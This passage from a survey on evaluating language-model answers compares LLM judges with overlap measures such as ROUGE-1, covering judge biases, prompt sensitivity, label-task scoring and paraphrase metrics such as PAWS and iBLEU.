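All three prompts call for a brief explanation and for the verdict in JSON, a text format with named fields. This makes the verdict easy to extract, but a judge may not follow the format, so researchers need a rule for malformed replies. A judge that followed any of these prompts correctly would rate "It opened in 1998" above "The museum opened in 1989", the reverse of ROUGE-1's order.

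Judges can also pick the better of two answers, often without a reference. Much of the evidence about their biases comes from such comparisons, so it may not fully apply to a judge that checks one answer against a reference.

### Evidence that judges agree with people

In *MobQA*, Asano, Kasuga and colleagues (2025) compared language-model judges with overlap measures. Their benchmark consists of questions in Japanese about records of people's movements, such as how a person's Monday differed from their Tuesday. They used accuracy to score questions with a definite answer. For the 1,800 free-form questions, they had people rate answers for faithfulness to the data and for informativeness, then calculated how well each automatic measure correlated with the ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations for questions about a single day and about a whole week.

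| Measure | Faithfulness, day | Faithfulness, week | Informativeness, day | Informativeness, week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
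| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Every judge agreed with the human ratings more closely than every other measure did, in all four columns. But the judges' prompt included the movement data and human notes on it, while the overlap measures used only the reference. The ROUGE results may also be worse because the text is in Japanese. If the researchers used the standard tokeniser, it would have deleted all the Japanese characters and compared only digits and Latin letters. They did not test ROUGE-1. None of the judges reached Reiter's threshold of 0.7, so even they were not very accurate.

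Jiang and colleagues compared six systems that let a language model store and retrieve information from long conversations. They scored the systems' answers by word-overlap F1 and by using GPT-4o-mini as a judge with each of the three prompts above. In the paper's worked examples, this F1 is identical to ROUGE-1. The correct answer "The total duration was 18 days" scores 0.50 against the reference "18 days", and the wrong answer "five items" also scores 0.50 against "three items". The table shows each system's scores, with ranks in brackets.

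| System | Word-overlap F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 (1) | 0.602 (2) | 0.781 (1) | 0.649 (2) |
| MAGMA | 0.467 (2) | 0.670 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 (3) | 0.553 (3) | 0.589 (3) | 0.552 (3) |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 (4) | 0.294 (5) | 0.298 (5) | 0.289 (5) |
| AMem | 0.116 (5) | 0.480 (4) | 0.512 (4) | 0.482 (4) |
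| MemSkill | 0.082 (6) | 0.221 (6) | 0.220 (6) | 0.127 (6) |

Jiang and colleagues find that F1 and the judge's scores disagree sharply. The clearest case is AMem, which has less than half of SimpleMem's F1, but the judge scores it much higher than SimpleMem under all three prompts. They explain that AMem rephrases what it has stored, so its correct answers share few words with the references.

But the rankings are closer than this suggests. F1 and the Nemori prompt rank only one pair of systems differently, AMem and SimpleMem. The Nemori prompt's ranking also differs from each of the other two prompts' rankings on one pair, Nemori and MAGMA. Switching from the Nemori prompt to another prompt therefore changed the ranking as much as switching to F1 did. Under the MAGMA and Nemori prompts, the system from the same paper as the prompt ranked first, and three members of the team had also built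 MAGMA. The paper reports no human check of the judge, so its results can't show whether F1 or the judge ranked AMem correctly.

Other researchers have checked reference-based judges against people and found closer agreement on questions with definite answers. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), another test of memory in AI agents, the judge's verdicts matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had 11 people label answers to multiple-choice, reading and mathematics questions. The judge's labels matched 97.5% of their 3,212 labels.

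A judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still give a biased average score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge was stricter on 10.8% of all answers, rejecting ones the raters accepted, and more lenient on only 0.9%. The model's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the raters.

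Some language-model judges do worse than an overlap score. On four reading datasets, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues extracted each model's final answer and scored it with ROUGE-L, which agreed with their checked labels 67% to 77% of the time. Qwen3-14B, used as a judge, agreed with the labels about 81% to 90% of the time. JudgeLM-33B, a larger model trained specifically for grading, agreed only 32% to 54% of the time.

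### Biases towards machine-written text and position

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested whether language-model judges' choices depend on how much a machine-written summary overlaps with a human one. They collected 6,744 machine-written summaries of news and how-to articles and over 94,000 judgements from nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each judgement, the judge read the article, a human summary and a machine-written one, and chose the better summary. They kept both summaries to about 100 words and measured overlap as the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, BLEU-1 and BLEU-4.

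They presented every pair of summaries in both orders. If a judge picked the same summary both times, they counted that as a preference. If it picked the summary in the same position both times, they recorded a tie.

The judges rarely preferred the human summary at any level of overlap. Their preference for the machine-written summary grew as overlap fell, except in the smallest Gemma model. The paper presents most of its results as charts and gives few effect sizes, but it does report that Mistral 7B preferred the machine-written summary less than 25% of the time once the overlap was above 0.5. Ordinary machine summaries never exceeded an overlap of 0.55, so the researchers created closer ones by asking models to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

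Position bias, by contrast, was strongest when the two summaries were similar. Larger judges tended to choose the summary shown last, and smaller ones the summary shown first.

If the judges' preference is a bias, it would distort a benchmark in the opposite direction to ROUGE-1, which penalises summaries that differ from the human one. But Fang and colleagues did not ask people which summary was better, so some of the judges' choices may have been right. Part of the trend is also expected, because judges have little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. The judges did not know that one summary was the reference, so the study doesn't test whether they would grade an answer fairly against it.

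Stronger judges do not entirely solve the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Most did so more often on a harder benchmark, three of them at least 2.4 times as often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models tested, changed their verdicts less often on the harder benchmark.

A judge may also favour models from its own company. To check for this, Asano and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had graded. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, and the researchers concluded that any such bias was limited. However, for informativeness on the weekly questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its own answers 3.22 out of 5 and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 2.81, while GPT-4o gave them 2.48 and 2.46. Either judge could be favouring its own company's model,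 or GPT-4o may just give fewer high marks.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

Unlike ROUGE-1, a language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same texts, even with its randomness setting at zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

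Yorke also varied the judge's instructions. One version asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. This lowered the overall score by 4.09 points, and the share of results that changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in a rerun. Another version told the judge to prioritise accuracy, which changed more individual results than a rerun but barely affected the overall score. Judges' averages, like ROUGE-1's, are thus more dependable than their grades for single answers.

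Changing the judge can matter more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three companies regrade 4,000 pairs of answers on which users of Chatbot Arena had already voted. They measured agreement between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the users' ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. A researcher who happened to choose the worst judge would have learned little about which systems people prefer. (Each pair had only one vote, so some of the disagreement may come from the voters.)

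A newer or larger judge is not always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive versions of MiniMax's judge. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 gave a robust improvement.

This makes it hard to compare scores over time. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists the original judges of several well-known benchmarks, and they include dated models such as GPT-4o from May 2024. If a company withdraws such a model, nobody can score a new system in exactly the same way. Researchers can't always rescale the old scores either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that no single conversion formula works when the new judge reverses the order of two answers. It recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of answers before using it, and regrading the old answers if their order has changed.

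### The cost of grading

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate the computation needed to grade an answer as twice the judge's parameter count times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. By this estimate, a judge that explains its reasoning uses many times more computation than one that replies "True" or "False". In their tests, the explanations did not improve accuracy.

They also trained a smaller grader, with 210 million parameters, on about a million answers that a large judge had labelled. It agreed with the large judge's labels on 89.2% of answers in the reading tasks, compared with 73.0% for the method based on ROUGE-L. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor, so grading the 12,800 answers per method in the FedDPA experiments would take about 43 minutes. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to prefer ROUGE-1 for English questions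 with definite answers, the kind they trained the small grader to mark. They have not yet extended it to summaries or other open-ended writing, where a fast alternative to ROUGE-1 would be most useful.

### What each side has to show

The dispute is mainly about whether the choice of measure changes an experiment's conclusions. ROUGE-1 can give odd scores to many individual answers and still rank models correctly. Its defenders have to show that it ranks them correctly on each type of task in a benchmark, including when the models are close in quality.

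Supporters of task-specific measures have to show that ROUGE-1 would give a different winner, and that their own measure gives the right one. They also need a measure for free-text answers, which FlowerTune leaves out.

Before using a judge, researchers need to have people check it on the same type of task, with the same model and prompt. The judge also has to improve on ROUGE-1 by enough to justify its cost and the difficulty of repeating its results. The most direct comparison is a 2025 human study of ROUGE and a judge on factual answers, discussed under free-form questions. Labels are simpler to start with because a program can check them exactly.

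## When the answer is a label

The obvious measure for label tasks is accuracy, the share of items the model labels correctly. Using ROUGE-1 instead does no harm if it produces the same number, which it does when two conditions hold. If either fails, ROUGE-1 can be far above or below accuracy.

### When ROUGE-1 equals accuracy

Average ROUGE-1 equals accuracy if the model always writes exactly one of the labels and nothing else, and no two labels share a word. A right answer then matches the reference and scores 1, while a wrong answer shares no words with it and scores 0. Capital letters and full stops don't matter, because the standard tokeniser removes them.

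The labels must still differ after tokenisation. If a sentiment task used "1" for positive and "-1" for negative, the tokeniser would delete the minus sign, and either answer would score 1 even when it was wrong.

The labels in a commonly used set usually share no words with each other. For example, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives the options for several entailment tasks in the Flan collection as "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say".

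The FedDPA results suggest that fine-tuned models usually write a bare label too. Each task had 200 test items, so accuracy could only be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points. Five tasks in the first benchmark have fixed labels: paraphrase detection, entailment, linguistic acceptability, word disambiguation and question classification. On these, Yang and colleagues report 30 scores for models tested on a client's own task, and another 20 from a repeat with a different federated algorithm. All 50 are multiples of 0.5. Only one in 50 two-decimal numbers is a multiple of 0.5, so this can't be a coincidence. ROUGE-1 was almost certainly the same as accuracy on these tasks.

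The second benchmark has four tasks with fixed labels, and 23 of the 24 scores are multiples of 0.5. The exception is 84.25 for one version of FedDPA on entailment. The average printed in the same row is correct only with that value, so it isn't a misprint. A score of 84.25 over 200 answers is a total of 168.5 points, so at least one answer must have received partial credit. A three-word answer such as "yes it does" would get half a point against the reference "yes".

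### Extra words around a label

A model that has not learned the expected format may put the label in a sentence. If the reference is "positive", the correct answer "The sentiment is positive" scores 0.40, while the wrong answer "not positive" scores 0.67 because it has fewer unmatched words.

Suppose a model always answers in the form "The sentiment is …". Its right answers score 0.4 and its wrong ones 0, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.4 times its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, it scores 0.36, while a model that answers with only one of the two labels, chosen at random, scores about 0.50. Fine-tuning that only taught the first model to leave out the extra words would raise its score from 0.36 to 0.90 without correcting any answers.

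This is a concern in federated experiments, which often compare models that have learned a task's format with models that have not. Yang and colleagues also averaged the scores of each client's model over all eight tasks. A model trained only to restore punctuation scored 97.36 on that task but averaged 22.66 overall, so its average on the other seven tasks was about 12.

That is much worse than guessing. Four of the seven tasks offer two options each, so guessing a bare option on those four would average about 29 across all seven, even with zero on the other three. The model evidently rarely answered with one of the options. The two FedDPA models for the same client averaged about 76 and 77. Some of that large improvement must come from learning how to present an answer, but ROUGE-1 does not show how much.

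A model can also gain by naming every label. If there are *k* one-word labels, an answer that lists them all has one matching word out of *k* and scores 2/(*k* + 1). Guessing scores 1/*k* on average, which is always lower. With two labels, "positive negative" scores 0.67 on every item, compared with an average of 0.50 for guessing. Giving only one label has a higher expected score only if the model is more than 67% sure of it. This probably matters little when researchers use ROUGE-1 only for testing, but it could matter if they trained a model to maximise the score.

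### Options that share words

In some tasks the options are phrases that differ from item to item. A coreference item, for example, might offer "the bee" and "the flower". If the right answer is "the bee", a model that picks "the flower" still scores 0.50 because both phrases contain "the".

The effect on the average is easy to calculate for a model that always writes one of the options. Let *A* be its accuracy, and let *o* be the average ROUGE-1 between the wrong options it picks and the right ones. The model earns 1 on a share *A* of the items and an average of *o* on the remaining 1 − *A*, so

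score = *A* + (1 − *A*)*o*.

This simplifies to *o* + (1 − *o*)*A*, which is linear in the accuracy *A*. A model that is always wrong scores *o* instead of 0, and each extra point of accuracy adds only 1 − *o* points to the score. With four options and *o* = 0.3, guessing has an accuracy of 0.25 and scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. A 10-point gain in accuracy raises ROUGE-1 by 7 points.

| Options | *o* | Score from guessing | Score at 90% accuracy | Gain shown for 10 points of accuracy |
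|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", "negative" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Four options that share some words | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.93 | 7 |
| "the bee", "the flower" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 5 |
| "plausible", "not plausible" | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 3.3 |

The last pair comes from a real cause-and-effect task in Super-NaturalInstructions. A model that picked one of the two labels at random would score 0.83 on it.

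The FedDPA results on coreference fit this pattern. None of the ten scores for that task is a multiple of 0.5, which is what we would expect if wrong choices earned partial credit. The model trained only on its own client's data scored 68.55, and the better FedDPA version scored 77.93. The paper does not report *o*, but if it were 0.3 and the models always chose an option, solving the equation for *A* would give accuracies of about 55% and 68%. The first model may therefore be only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, and the gap in accuracy between the models may be larger than the gap in their scores.

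ROUGE-1 can have these faults and still correlate very highly with accuracy. If *o* is the same for every model, plotting the scores against accuracy gives a rising straight line, so Pearson's correlation is 1 whatever the line's intercept and steepness. The models are also in the correct order in that case, so a researcher who only wants to know which model is best loses only some sensitivity to small differences.

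However, *o* can vary between models, because it depends on which wrong options they pick. One model might be right 70% of the time and score 0.73, because its mistakes share few words with the right option (*o* = 0.1). Another might be right only 66% of the time but score 0.80 and rank higher, because the wrong options it picks tend to closely resemble the right one (*o* = 0.4). This is most likely on tasks with several long options, such as HellaSwag.

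### How well overlap tracks accuracy in practice

Wang and colleagues checked their decision to use ROUGE-L for every task in Super-NaturalInstructions by comparing ROUGE-L with accuracy on the types of task that researchers usually regard as classification. These tasks have very short reference answers. Across several models and these task types, the correlation between the two scores was 0.970, and they concluded that ROUGE-L is a good proxy for accuracy on classification tasks. The result also applies to ROUGE-1 when the reference is a single word.

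ROUGE-L and accuracy differed noticeably on some types of task. Wang and colleagues explained that these types include some tasks where the model has to compose text. This is plausible because a composed answer can share many words with the reference without matching it exactly. Answer options that share words with each other would also cause gaps, particularly in coreference, one of the benchmark's categories.

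A correlation of 0.970 is strong evidence that ROUGE-L rises with accuracy. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because it covers different task types as well as different models, and both measures will be higher on the task types that are much easier. For the reasons above, the correlation also doesn't show how large the gaps between models are.

Another of the team's tests shows how high guessing can score. They scored a program that ignored the question and copied the answer from a randomly chosen example in the prompt. Because they had balanced the labels, copying was roughly equivalent to guessing on classification tasks. The program's ROUGE-L was 28.5 on the English tasks and 50.3 on the tasks in other languages. On these, GPT-3 scored 51.3, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 52.8. Both models barely beat the copying program,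 though their scores alone might suggest that they could do about half of the work. The team's own multilingual model scored 66.1.

*Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* (Lou and Yin, 2023) used the same English test tasks but reported exact match for the label tasks, ROUGE-L for the tasks where the model composes text, and ROUGE-L over both groups together. The table shows four of the models. Tk-Instruct is Wang and colleagues' model, here in a much smaller version, and Pick&Rank is Lou and Yin's method for making a model focus on the most important sentences in its instructions.

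| Model | Exact match, label tasks | ROUGE-L, composed text | ROUGE-L, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| ChatGPT | 46.9 | 56.8 | 52.4 |
| Pick&Rank | 30.6 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| Tk-Instruct | 28.6 | 39.4 | 33.6 |

All three columns rank these models in the same order, which supports Wang and colleagues' view of ROUGE-L as a guide to overall performance. But the combined score doesn't show that GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT comes mostly from labels. The lead is about 10.5 points overall, but 17.6 on labels and only 2.5 on composed text.

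### Separating the format from the meaning

A model can fail a label task by choosing the wrong label or by writing something that isn't one of the labels. In Lou and Yin's examples of the second failure, Tk-Instruct answered "March" when the instructions allowed only "yes" or "no", and "calorie" when the choices were "entails" and "neutral". Exact match and ROUGE-1 both score these answers 0, the same as a wrong label.

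Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They were testing a way to make models follow instructions more closely. As the model writes each word, the method also computes what it would write under a distorted instruction, such as one telling it to always answer with the opposite, and steers it away from those words. The main measure was ROUGE-L, but the researchers also picked out 58 classification tasks from the 119 English test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions and scored them in three further ways:

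- Exact match requires the answer to be the reference label.
- Label adherence requires the answer to be any of the task's labels, whether right or wrong. The researchers collected the labels from the task's reference answers.
- Label coherence requires the answer to mean the same as the reference label. The researchers compared it with a list of equivalent expressions, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

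They wrote the lists by hand, using answers that models gave in their experiments. For example, "Valid" and "entails" count as "entailment", "Unknown" counts as "neutral", and "No" counts as "not plausible".

The next table shows the results of these measures and ROUGE-1 for five answers when the reference is "positive" and the only other label is "negative". In this example, the list of equivalents for "positive" includes "favourable" and "the sentiment is positive".

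| Answer | ROUGE-1 | Exact match | Label adherence | Label coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sentiment is positive | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| favourable | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| negative | 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not positive | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Label coherence is the only one of the four measures that accepts all three correct answers and rejects both wrong ones. ROUGE-1 gives the most partial credit to "not positive", which is wrong in both format and meaning, so its partial credit does not track adherence or coherence.

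Kim and colleagues compared versions of Tk-Instruct with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and found that the choice of measure affected which model looked best. Exact match, which counts only answers identical to the right label, rose with size. But before they applied their method, the 3-billion model wrote a valid label more often than the 11-billion one (label adherence) and conveyed the right meaning more often (label coherence). They suggest that larger models are better at keeping strictly to instructions, while smaller ones are better at giving answers with the right meaning. The first half of that explanation fits the exact-match results but not the label-adherence results.

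A model can also have high adherence without doing the task. On tasks with two labels, the 3-billion model nearly always wrote a valid label but often gave the same one, such as "True", for most items.

### Scoring labels as labels

The three main alternatives to ROUGE-1 for labels are exact match, mapping each answer to a label, and rank classification. Each has a different drawback.

Exact match is the simplest alternative. Lou and Yin treat it as equivalent to accuracy on classification tasks. It gives no credit for a wrong option that shares a word with the right one, so "the flower" scores 0 against "the bee". But it also gives no credit for a correct answer in other words. "The sentiment is positive" scores 0 against "positive", even lower than the 0.40 it gets from ROUGE-1. Exact match therefore suits fine-tuned models that have learned to write only the label, and is unfair to models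 that haven't.

Mapping reduces that unfairness. A program searches each answer for a label and compares the label with the reference. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), for example, the program first looks for phrases such as "The answer is (A)" and then for a letter from A to D standing alone in the last sentence. A hand check of 200 answers, some of them numerical, found that the program had extracted 98.5% correctly. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar figure, 98.7% of 500 responses, for a program that extracts answers to mathematics questions. Of the failures, 47% were responses that gave several contradictory answers, and most of the others were extremely long.

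These error rates are low, but someone has to write and check the rules, and the rules can introduce errors. *EffGen* (2026) describes rules for several kinds of answer. For short factual answers, the program first looks for an exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. If there is none, it accepts any answer within two single-character changes of the reference. This allows for small spelling mistakes, but it would also accept "1989" for "1998". Applied to labels, the same rule would accept "unacceptable" for "acceptable".

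When simple rules can't find the answer in a response, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, to extract it. This handles more varied wording but brings back some of the expense and unpredictability of a language-model judge.

Researchers must also decide what to do when no label can be found, and they don't agree:

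- *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records these cases separately but counts them as wrong when calculating accuracy.
- *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves them out of the calculation.
- *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, picks an option at random if the model gives no answer.

How a researcher scores unreadable answers makes little difference when nearly every answer is readable. *ABCD* finds that, for most models, about 98% of answers follow the requested format. The choice matters much more for a model that often ignores the format. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, with 720 right answers, 180 wrong ones and 100 that contain no recognisable option. Its accuracy is 72% if the unreadable answers count as wrong, 80% if the researcher leaves them out, and about 74.5% if a program picks an option at random for each of them.

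Rank classification avoids this problem because the model never writes an answer. The result is always one of the options, so the score is accuracy, and guessing among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time. However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, and the method doesn't test what the model would actually write. This second limitation was the main objection of Wang and colleagues and of Sadrieh.

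The probabilities can also mislead. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may split its probability among many ways of saying "yes". If it gives 0.30 to "yes", 0.25 to "definitely" and "of course" together, and 0.35 to "no", rank classification selects "no" even though the affirmative answers total 0.55. They therefore listed the options at the end of the question to show the model which words to use. This also makes a written answer more likely to match a label exactly. The coreference item that Yang and colleagues print from their Flan benchmark has such a list, which may help to explain why their models so often wrote bare labels.

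Wei and colleagues themselves used different measures for different Flan tasks: accuracy or exact match for label tasks, ROUGE for data-to-text and BLEU for translation. Their results table for label tasks also lists the score expected from random guessing, such as 50% for paraphrase detection and 33.3% for most entailment tasks. Readers can see from this that 43.9% on one of the harder entailment datasets is only about ten points better than chance.

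Researchers who already report ROUGE-1 can add exact match with little extra work, because they can compute it from their saved answers. If the two scores are equal on a task, as they probably were for most of FedDPA's label tasks, using ROUGE-1 did not distort the result. If they differ, reading a few dozen answers should show whether the cause is extra words, shared words or correct answers in an unexpected form.

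## Paraphrase: the same meaning in other words

"Paraphrase" can refer to two tasks. In paraphrase detection, a model reads two sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing, so its answer is a label. In paraphrase generation, the model reads one sentence and writes another with the same meaning. A results table can list both under the same heading, but a high ROUGE-1 score on detection doesn't show how well a model generates paraphrases.

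### The paraphrase scores in FedDPA

Yang and colleagues' two benchmarks each have a "Paraphrase" column, and in both the task is to detect paraphrases. One column uses Quora Question Pairs, a collection of questions from the website Quora, and the other uses PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with very similar wording. The best version of FedDPA scored 90.50 on PAWS, so it almost certainly labelled 181 of the 200 test pairs correctly.

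That number comes from comparing the model's label with the stored label. ROUGE-1 never compared the two sentences, so the score is no evidence that ROUGE-1 can grade a written paraphrase or that the model can write one.

### Right answers that score 0 and wrong ones that score 1

ROUGE-1 usually compares a model's paraphrase with a reference paraphrase of the same input. This can go wrong because a good paraphrase may share no words with the reference, while a sentence with a different meaning may share all of them. The flight examples in this table come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019).

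| Answer | Reference | Same meaning? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your age? | How old are you? | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flights to Florida from NYC | Flights from New York to Florida | Yes | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Flights from Florida to New York | Flights from New York to Florida | No | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| The patient has no cancer | The patient has cancer | No | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

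ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which depend on word order, give the reversed flight a lower score than ROUGE-1 does, but they still score it above the correct paraphrase.

ROUGE-1 is worse at detecting negation in longer sentences. If an answer repeats an *m*-word reference and adds "not", its ROUGE-1 score is 2*m*/(2*m* + 1), which is 0.89 for a four-word reference and 0.98 for a twenty-word reference.

### PAWS and pairs with the same words

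Zhang and colleagues used two methods to produce misleading pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Their dataset, PAWS, contains 108,463 pairs.

The first method swaps words within a sentence. A program tags each word with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then fills each position with a word or phrase from the same sentence that has the same tag, and a language model picks the most natural result. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Each word is used exactly once, so the two sentences have a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 unless an annotator later corrected the grammar. Five people then judged each pair, and the majority found that the meanings differed in 51,197 of the 61,615 swapped pairs (83%).

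The second method translates a sentence into German and back, which tends to change the wording slightly but keep the meaning. Raters accepted about 95% of these pairs as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods to obtain many paraphrases and non-paraphrases, all with high word overlap.

A BERT model trained on Quora's pairs labelled over 90% of them correctly but only 33% of the PAWS pairs from the same source. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85%. A simpler model that used only which words each sentence contained could not learn the task even with those examples. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so no cut-off score would reliably separate the paraphrases from the other pairs.

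Pairs with the same words but different meanings are much rarer in ordinary text than in PAWS. Among the 400,000 pairs in the original Quora collection, only about 1,000 have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. PAWS therefore shows that ROUGE-1 can't detect this kind of error, but it doesn't show that models often make it.

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) looks for paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

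Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, ran a similar test in French, using sentences in which people had replaced words with synonyms or with similar-looking words that mean something else. They tested BLEU, edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR, a translation measure that can also match synonyms. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall in finding paraphrases. With these cut-offs, all four measures classified every pair as a paraphrase, which was correct for only 33% of pairs.

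That figure makes the measures look worse than necessary, because rejecting every pair would have been right about 66% of the time. But even 66% is below the 74% that the language model Phi-4 scored by answering "yes" or "no". The researchers did not test ROUGE.

### Why copying the input scores well

A paraphrase should keep the meaning of the input but change its wording. ROUGE-1 does not measure whether the wording changed, because it compares the answer only with the reference. If a model copies the input unchanged, its score is the overlap between the input and the reference, which is often high because people keep many of a sentence's words when they rephrase it.

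Changing a word also risks losing a match with the reference. Suppose the reference keeps a given input word with probability *p*, and when it replaces the word, the model has probability *q* of choosing the same replacement. The model then gets a match with probability *p* if it keeps the word and (1 − *p*)*q* if it replaces it. If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, these probabilities are 60% and 12%. Even if the reference keeps only 30% of the words, replacing one gives a better chance of a match only if *q* is above about 43%.

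*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this effect. The input is "NLP is a potential research field" (NLP is natural language processing). One of the paraphrases that people gave full marks is "NLP is a promising study area", which the table uses as the reference.

| Answer | Human score | ROUGE-1 with the reference | ROUGE-1 with the input |
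|---|---|---|---|
| NLP is a potential research field (copy) | 0, by definition | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| NLP is a promising research field | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The NLP field has high potential | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The copy's ROUGE-1 score is three times as high as that of the only answer with full marks. The copy with one word changed scores highest, because the new word happens to be in the reference.

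Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, tested copying on three datasets commonly used for paraphrase generation. They compared it with the best published results of the time, using BLEU and METEOR on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | BLEU, best system | BLEU, copying | METEOR, best system | METEOR, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 43.5 | 41.6 | 33.6 | 38.6 |
| Tweets linking to the same page | 45.7 | 65.3 | 20.2 | 41.7 |
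| Captions of the same image | 44.0 | 19.0 | 34.7 | 23.9 |

On the tweets, copying the input still beat the best system's BLEU score after Mao and Lee cut off the first 42% of each sentence. Copying did badly on the captions because different people described the same picture independently and often mentioned different things. Human raters gave those pairs 3.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.82 for the Quora pairs, so the captions are questionable as paraphrases.

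The systems in this comparison are old, and Mao and Lee did not use ROUGE. But the score for copying the input depends only on the dataset and the measure, so better models do not change it. Researchers who report ROUGE-1 for paraphrases can also compute it for an unchanged copy of each input. If copying scores 0.58 and a model scores 0.60, the model may have learned to change very little.

### iBLEU and its penalty for copying

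One remedy is to subtract points for similarity to the input. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed a measure called iBLEU that does this:

iBLEU = *α* × BLEU(answer, references) − (1 − *α*) × BLEU(answer, input).

The weight *α* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a larger penalty for copying. Sun and Zhou used iBLEU to tune a system that paraphrased English sentences by translating them into Chinese and back. Two people then rated its paraphrases of 100 sentences, giving 200 ratings for each setting.

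| *α* | BLEU with references | BLEU with input | Ratings of "same meaning" | Ratings of "almost same" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 114 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 92 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 91 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 60 | 9 |

The penalty greatly reduced copying, but the system also changed the meaning more often. With *α* below 0.6, its sentences became incomprehensible. Sun and Zhou found the best balance with *α* between 0.7 and 0.9, and suggested choosing the value to suit the application. A search engine that rephrases queries to find more results, for example, needs more variety.

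The same penalty would work with ROUGE-1 in place of BLEU, but it might not rank the answers correctly. In the NLP example with *α* = 0.8, the copy scores 0.20, the one-word change 0.37 and the best paraphrase 0.03. The order matches the human scores only if *α* is below 0.4. The penalty lowers the scores of copies, but the first part of the formula still gives higher scores to answers that use the reference's words.

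### Agreement with human ratings

Shen and colleagues tested how well these measures agree with people's ratings of paraphrases. They used two datasets:

- Twitter-Para has 761 English input sentences and 7,159 candidate paraphrases.
- BQ-Para has 550 Chinese input sentences with about ten candidates each, which paraphrasing programs wrote.

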